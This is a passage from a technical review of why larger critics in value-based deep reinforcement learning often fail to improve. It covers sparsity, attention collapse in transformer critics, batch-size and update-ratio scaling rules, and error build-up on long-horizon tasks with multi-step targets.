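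The large dense critic also had a lower feature rank than the small one and more dormant neurons late in training. Rank here is the number of singular values above a fixed threshold, so it isn't comparable with the 99 per cent measure. These results are some of the most direct evidence that low rank and dormancy can both get worse with size, even in a network with layer normalisation. Sparsity raised the rank and largely prevented dormancy. Resets substantially improved the large dense agent but did not help the sparse one, which suggests that the sparse agent had not lost plasticity.

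These tests enlarged and pruned both the actor and the critic. A smaller test with image inputs, on two tasks with five runs each, changed only the critic. Widening the dense critic brought gradual gains, and removing 80 per cent of its weights made those gains larger, so sparsity can help even a critic that was not failing.

### Why fewer weights can help

Fewer weights change with each update in a sparse layer. In the two-weight example, removing seven of every eight copied features would undo the eightfold increase in step size. But in the learning-rate tests, smaller steps gave only part of the benefit of pruning.

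Sparsity also makes the units in a layer more different from one another. In a dense layer with 1,024 inputs, every unit receives all 1,024. If a random mask removes 90 per cent of the connections, each unit receives about 102 inputs, and any two units share only about 10. This should make it harder for many units to learn the same feature, which would help keep the rank high.

Gradient measurements support this idea, though not conclusively. Ma and colleagues found that gradients for different states were about equally correlated in sparse and dense networks before training, but became much more correlated in the dense networks during training. Sparsity thus seems to limit a problem that develops as the network learns.

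Pooling and token sharing also reduce the number of independent weights while keeping many units. Sokar and Castro got higher scores when they removed weights only from the connection after the encoder than when they removed weights throughout the network. This held for gradual pruning, a fixed random pattern and a method that rearranges connections during training. In these image-based agents, most of the benefit of sparsity appears to come from that one connection.

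### Attention collapse in transformer critics

Dong and colleagues looked for a fault specific to transformers. Besides one token for each number in the state and action, their critic has a value token, from which it computes Q. In each layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The attention weights in this average come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Their entropy measures how widely token i spreads its attention:

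H_i = −Σ A_ij · log A_ij

A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. With four tokens and equal weights of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.17, and the layer passes on almost nothing from three of the tokens.

Attention entropy fell as the critics grew and came close to zero in the largest ones. Dong and colleagues call this attention collapse. The collapse was mildest on the two sets of button puzzles, where the plain transformer still improved slightly with size. It could explain why the largest critic's value estimates were so uneven, because a critic that depends on one or two inputs can react too strongly to small changes in them and miss changes in the others.

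Their method, Transformer Q-Learning (TQL), adds an entropy term to the usual loss:

critic loss = TD loss − average over layers of (α · H)

Each layer has its own coefficient α, which training adjusts by minimising α · (H − target). If a layer's entropy is 0.5 and its target is 3, raising α lowers this expression, so training raises α and increases the pressure to spread attention. Once the entropy exceeds the target, α shrinks and the pressure fades. Since α is always positive, the term never pushes entropy down. The value token has a separate coefficient because it has to gather information from all the other tokens.

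Dong and colleagues choose the target entropy by starting at 80 per cent of the maximum and searching nearby values. For 40 state and action numbers plus the value token, the maximum is log 41, or 3.71, so the search starts at about 2.97, the entropy of equal attention to about 20 tokens. The target is 0.5 lower in the last layer. Because these targets are below the maximum, the critic can still favour some inputs.

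This control produced the 43 per cent gain from the smallest critic to the largest. On the five tasks with two cubes, the largest critic succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the plain transformer of the same size. Over all 25 tasks, TQL averaged 40 per cent success and the best existing method averaged 34 per cent, but each figure has a spread of about 7 points.

Dong and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the two-cube tasks with the largest critic. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the entropy term. A constant reward for high entropy, with no target, recovered only part of that drop, as did a single coefficient shared by all layers and tokens. Doubling the number of layers at the same total size barely changed TQL's performance (66 per cent compared with 67), and the plain transformer collapsed at both depths.

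### Is attention collapse a cause?

Dong and colleagues changed the attention entropy and performance changed with it, so the evidence for attention collapse is more than a correlation. They also tried three remedies from supervised learning, including normalising the numbers the layer uses to compute its attention weights. These raised both entropy and success rates, though less consistently than TQL. Since several methods had both effects, the gain is unlikely to depend on one detail of TQL's loss.

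But the entropy term also limits which functions the critic can easily learn, so it might improve performance by making the critic smoother, not only by preventing collapse. A more direct test would be to force a small, successful critic to concentrate its attention and see whether it fails. It would also help to know whether entropy falls before or after the value estimates deteriorate. Training the same large transformer on recorded returns could show whether bootstrapping is necessary for the collapse.

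Another weakness of the 43 per cent gain is that Dong and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for their largest critic, while two of the comparison methods kept their standard settings at every size. Some of the difference in scaling could come from this tuning. All the experiments used offline data from simulated robot-arm tasks, with three runs per task and at most 26 million parameters, so they do not show what would happen online or in much larger critics.

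Attention collapse can't be the general reason that large critics fail, because ordinary feedforward critics, which have no attention weights, also got worse with size in the same experiments.

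## How size trades off against batch size, updates and task length

Most of the experiments so far enlarged a critic but kept the other training settings at values that suited a small one, which may explain some of the apparent harm from size. For example, wide Atari networks declined less when Obando-Ceron and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the width. The batch size, the update-to-data ratio and the length of the task also matter.

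### More updates call for smaller batches

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how the best settings change with the update-to-data ratio. They ran SAC on four Gym tasks, BRO on seven DeepMind Control tasks, and PQL, an agent for massively parallel simulation, on a robot-arm task. They kept the network size fixed and searched over batch sizes and learning rates for the values that reached a target score with the least data. On the DeepMind Control tasks, these values followed power laws in the ratio U:

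best batch size ∝ U^(−0.47)

best learning rate ∝ U^(−0.26)

When the ratio rises from 1 to 8, the best batch size falls to about 38 per cent of its old value and the best learning rate to about 58 per cent. For the running cheetah, the rule gives a batch size of 560 at a ratio of 1 and 208 at a ratio of 8. The exponents on the Gym tasks were −0.33 and −0.30.

Rybkin and colleagues attribute the batch rule to overfitting. They compared the TD error on the whole replay buffer with the error on the 16 newest transitions. Higher ratios widened the gap and smaller batches narrowed it, probably because each transition then appears in fewer updates. They attribute the learning-rate rule to plasticity loss, since high learning rates made the weights grow. Both patterns were noisy.

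Agents that kept the settings tuned for one ratio needed more data at other ratios, especially high ones. Experiments that raise only the ratio, including several on rank and dormancy, therefore probably overstate the harm from extra updates. Some of the harm is still real, because many of DQN's units became dormant at a high ratio even when Sokar and colleagues lowered the learning rate.

### Small critics and large batches

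Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, also varied the critic's size. (Preston Fu led this study. Justin Fu led the 2019 study of problems small enough to solve exactly.) They tested critics 256 to 4,096 units wide, batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions and update-to-data ratios of 1 to 8. They used BRO on 17 tasks and SimbaV2 on two of them. They searched all three settings fully on four humanoid tasks, with at least five runs per combination, and reused results from the original BRO study for the other 13. BRO and SimbaV2 both have normalised, residual critics, so the results may not apply to plain ones.

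To measure generalisation, Fu and colleagues let the agent play in a second copy of the environment and never trained it on the transitions it collected there. On a humanoid crawling task, wider critics had lower TD error on this held-out data. Larger batches reduced the training error at every width, but in critics with 256 or 512 units they left the held-out error unchanged or raised it. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network with too much capacity memorises its training data, because the wider critics had lower error on both the training and held-out data.

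In their explanation, a large batch averages out more of the noise in each update, so the critic moves more directly towards its current targets. A small critic can't fit one group of transitions without shifting its estimates for others, and the target network then copies those shifts into later targets. Small batches reduce this problem because their noisier updates follow the poor targets less closely.

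Held-out TD error measures how closely a critic's predictions match its own targets. Those targets can be wrong in a consistent way, so a low error does not mean that the values are right.

### The passive critic

Fu and colleagues trained a second, passive critic alongside the main one to find out whether the small critics or their targets caused the problem. The passive critic learned to fit the main critic's targets but did not produce targets or influence the agent's actions. They varied the widths of the two critics independently.

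Widening the main critic reduced the passive critic's error much more than widening the passive critic itself. A passive critic with 2,048 units still had a high held-out error when its targets came from a main critic with 512, while passive critics with only 512 or 1,024 units fitted the targets of a 2,048-unit main critic well. A large network therefore still generalises poorly if a small critic supplies its targets.

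This is good evidence that the problem lies mainly outside the network that fits the targets. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the targets, because the main critic also trains the actor, which collects the data. A wider main critic could therefore lead to data that are easier to fit as well as better targets.

### How much does the wrong batch size cost?

Fu and colleagues fitted a rule for the largest batch a critic can use before its held-out error rises. For a critic with N parameters, it is

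batch size = a / ( U^α · (1 + b · N^(−β)) )

On the crawling task, a is about 1,681, α is 0.30, b is about 60 million and β is 1.12. These constants give the following batch sizes:

| Parameters | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 135 | 72 |
| 10 million | 899 | 482 |
| 100 million | 1,577 | 845 |

A batch of 128 is about right for the smallest critic at a ratio of 1 but about 12 times too small for the largest. A comparison that uses 128 for every critic would favour the smallest.

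A poorly chosen batch size does only moderate harm. In the full search, agents needed 52 per cent more data on average when their batches were 8 to 16 times too small, and 30 per cent more when they were 8 to 16 times too large. The rule's predictions were off by 49 per cent on average, but this mattered little because a wide range of batch sizes worked well. A poor choice of batch size can therefore hide the benefit of a larger critic, but it is unlikely to explain a collapse as large as the plain transformer's.

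### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

Fu and colleagues then asked whether extra compute should go into a larger critic or more updates. They used the relation

compute ∝ U × N × D

where D is the number of environment steps the agent needs to reach a given score. The relation leaves out the batch size because hardware can process a batch in parallel. Rybkin and colleagues include it, and the choice matters. By their fit for the DeepMind Control tasks, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 cuts the data needed by 28 per cent, so the number of updates rises 5.8-fold. But the best batch also shrinks, so the total arithmetic only rises about 2.2-fold.

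Extra updates and extra parameters both reduce D, with diminishing returns. For the six hard DeepMind Control tasks, the average fit is

D = 539,000 · ( 1 + (0.892/U)^0.77 + (668,000/N)^1.27 )

Here are the predictions for two critics that start at a ratio of 2, in millions of steps:

| Starting size | No change | Twice the parameters | Twice the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 1.15 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
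| 5 million parameters | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Doubling the critic's parameters or doubling the number of updates per environment step doubles the compute per step. For the small critic, doubling the parameters is better because it saves more data. It raises total compute by a factor of 1.67, compared with 1.79 for doubling the updates. For the larger critic, doubling the updates is better, raising total compute by a factor of 1.72, compared with 1.94 for doubling the parameters.

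This fit may understate the value of large critics, because the runs behind it used a batch size of 128 for every critic size. It also can't describe a critic that is too large, since the formula always predicts that less data is needed as N grows. But on a task in which a humanoid stands up, a critic of width 2,048 did worse than one of width 1,024 at low ratios.

On the four tasks with a full search, the fits predicted the data needed with an average error of 10.0 per cent at the sizes and ratios used for fitting, 14.9 per cent at values in between, and 18.0 per cent at values beyond that range. The tests beyond the fitted range went up to a width of 4,096 and a ratio of 16, so they give little evidence of how accurate the fits would be for critics hundreds of times larger.

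Fu and colleagues also used the fits to divide larger compute budgets between critic size and updates. Agents trained with this division reached the target score with the least data. Using all the extra compute for a larger critic required 11 per cent more data on average, and using it all for more updates required 26 per cent more.

The best division between model size and updates depends heavily on the task. In the fits, the best number of parameters grows as the best ratio raised to the power α/β, where α and β are the exponents for updates and size. If the ratio quadruples, the critic should grow 1.3-fold for the humanoid crawling task but 37-fold for h1-stand, another humanoid task. Even with more than 50 runs per setting on the crawling task, the best combination for a given budget was unpredictable because many combinations did about equally well. Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging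 the critic and raising the ratio slightly as a starting point.

### Batches that grow during training

The best batch size may also change within a run. Jongchan Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, argues that small batches suit early training, when the policy changes quickly, and large ones suit later training, when it has settled. The method measures the share δ of recent states in which the agent's preferred action has changed since an earlier check. It then sets the number of steps L that the agent plays before it next trains:

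L = L_max − κ · (L_max − L_min), where κ = log(δ/0.05) / log(0.95/0.05)

Shares below 5 per cent count as 5 per cent, and shares above 95 per cent count as 95 per cent. If L can range from 16 to 128 and 22 per cent of the preferred actions have changed, κ is about 0.5 and L is about 72. With 128 copies of the game, the batch is about 9,200 steps.

Park tested the method with PQN on ten Atari games, using three runs per game. In versions with 10 or 20 layers after the image encoder, adaptive batches beat two fixed batch sizes on eight of the ten. A large fixed batch scored below the default on most games.

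Adaptive batches did not make larger networks better in general. When both used them, normal-size PQN scored higher than the 20-layer version on six of the ten games. Some of the gain could also come from fewer updates. PQN makes a fixed number of updates after each stretch of play, so lengthening the stretch from 16 to 128 steps increases the batch size but also cuts the update-to-data ratio by a factor of eight. A test with BTR, an agent that uses a replay buffer, changed the batch size directly, and scores improved on four of five games.

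*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that the best batch size grows with training compute in the games *Starpilot* and *Craftax*. That trend concerns total compute, not critic size alone.

### Repeated steps inside the critic

A critic can also use more compute without more parameters. In *floq*, Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues (2025) built a critic that computes its estimate in several steps. It starts from a random number z. At each step, a network takes the state, the action and the current number as input and predicts how fast the number should change. The number after K steps is the Q-value. Every step uses the same weights, so adding steps doesn't add parameters.

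During training, the algorithm computes an ordinary bootstrapped target y, picks a random point between z and y, and trains the network to predict the velocity y − z at that point. If z is −40 and y is −10, the velocity is 30. With four equal steps, the number moves from −40 through −32.5, −25 and −17.5 to −10.

Extra steps can help only if the velocity depends on the current number. Agrawalla and colleagues found that the network tended to ignore that number unless the starting values covered a wide range. They also had to spread the number over many bins, as in HL-Gauss, before feeding it to the network.

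On 50 offline OGBench tasks, with three runs each, floq with its default settings averaged 56 per cent success, compared with 47 per cent for FQL, the same agent with an ordinary critic. In the five hardest environments, the averages were 34 and 21 per cent. Averaging eight ordinary critics takes as much compute as eight steps of floq but did worse. Deep residual critics using similar compute also did worse on the two mazes where they were tested. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute floq's advantage to the training signal at each intermediate step, which an ordinary residual network lacks.

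The method does not remove the limits on size. In the giant ant maze, 8 and 16 steps did worse than 4, and training errors often became unstable when there were too many steps. On the cube tasks, four-layer networks were unstable, so the researchers used two layers.

### How errors add up over long tasks

Even a well-tuned critic has to pass values back through many steps, so a bias of 0.1 in every backup can build up to 10 when γ = 0.99, as in fitted Q-iteration.

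A ten-step target adds up ten recorded rewards and then adds the critic's estimate, discounted by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If each backup still adds an error of 0.1, the total error is only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 1.05. A larger critic may reduce the error each backup adds, but it can't change the factor that multiplies it.

Seohong Park's June 2025 post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* focuses on task length. Park distinguishes solving more tasks from solving longer ones and argues that current Q-learning scales poorly to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem because its targets don't come from the network's own estimates. Park also points out that AlphaGo and the training of language models by reinforcement learning don't rely on one-step TD learning. This is weaker evidence, since both can easily generate new data and have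 less need to reuse old data.

### A billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested the argument on four of the hardest OGBench tasks: arranging eight cubes, two button puzzles and the giant humanoid maze. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. To rule out other difficulties, they gave the agents exact states instead of images and checked that the same kind of data was enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects.

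None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew. The researchers then made the networks of SAC+BC (a version of SAC that also imitates the data) up to 35 times larger, to a maximum of 591 million parameters. Larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell. Residual networks and transformers gave similar results.

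Park and colleagues used a simpler problem to measure the errors exactly. In their combination lock, the agent must choose the correct action out of two in each of H states in a row, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states.

The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the end. Its performance also dropped faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all, but 64-step targets worked much better with the default network. A small TD error therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a critic is accurate on a long task, which also limits what the held-out TD errors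 in Fu and colleagues' study can show.

With the same network, multi-step targets substantially improved SAC+BC on many of the robot tasks. They did not solve every task, because choosing actions over a long task is hard in its own right. Behaviour cloning, which has no critic, also failed on the task with eight cubes, so errors in the critic can't be the only reason for failure there. Splitting the behaviour cloning policy into one network that picks subgoals and another that picks actions to reach them gave it some success. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

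These experiments help explain why a larger critic may not improve results on long tasks, where errors can build up. But error build-up alone does not explain why a larger critic would do worse than a small one.

### Objections and follow-ups

*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a 2026 commentary on Park's post, distinguishes a critic's capacity from its ability to converge. A larger critic can represent the values more accurately, but bootstrapping can still move it away from them. In small demonstrations, a network with 64 hidden units could represent the correct values almost exactly, yet its errors grew as the chain of states became longer, although the test of chain length used only one run.

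Backups may not all have the same bias. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that their errors average to zero and are only weakly related. Such errors partly cancel, so the typical total error grows with the square root of the horizon. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, independent errors of typical size 0.1 add up to about 3.2, whereas a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to 100. With γ = 0.99, the total levels off at about 0.7 for independent errors and 10 for a constant bias.

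Real errors may not fit either the constant-bias model or the independent-error model. When Xu and colleagues lengthened a combination lock from 512 to 4,096 states, the error of one-step TD grew about 1,000-fold, whereas a constant bias should grow 8-fold and independent errors about 2.8-fold. So either the error at each step also grew, or the critic had not yet passed the values back along the whole chain.

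Multi-step targets have a cost of their own. Like full returns, they depend on the policy that produced the data, so poor recorded actions make them too low for a better policy. For n-step targets on a task of H steps, Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error of the first state's value as

(H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

L is the average squared TD error and A is the average value lost per recorded action. With H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, ten-step targets reduce the typical error from about 3.2 to 1.3 if A is 0.001, but raise it to about 9 if A is 0.01. In the combination lock, 64-step targets failed even when only 12 per cent of the recorded sequences contained a wrong action.

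Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, therefore extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic's value for that action is at least as high as its value for the best of several alternatives, sampled from a model of the behaviour in the data. Otherwise it uses the critic's estimate at that point. Across six groups of OGBench tasks, HQL reached 74 per cent success after offline and online training, compared with 49 per cent for eight-step targets. The same multi-step targets without this check did worst on average. On eight longer robot tasks, a version that chooses 25 actions at a time reached 82 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for 100-step targets, but with only one run per task.

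About 77 per cent of HQL's targets covered one step, 17 per cent covered two, and none covered more than six. The average was therefore under 1.5 steps, which shortens the chain of backups far less than ten-step targets do. The shorter chain alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain. Extending a few well-chosen targets may matter more than the average length. The check relies on the critic's own ranking of actions, so it could fail where that ranking is wrong.

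*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and penalises values that are inconsistent with the rewards recorded over longer stretches. In the giant humanoid maze, this method reached 75.7 per cent success, while one-step TD solved none of the five tasks and multi-step targets stopped improving beyond four steps. In random environments the penalty introduces bias, because a lucky sequence can earn more than the true expected value. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on the six groups of tasks, Long-Horizon Q-Learning averaged 62 per cent, between eight-step targets and HQL. All the methods in that comparison used the same critic architecture, so the large differences between them came from how they trained the critic rather than from its size.
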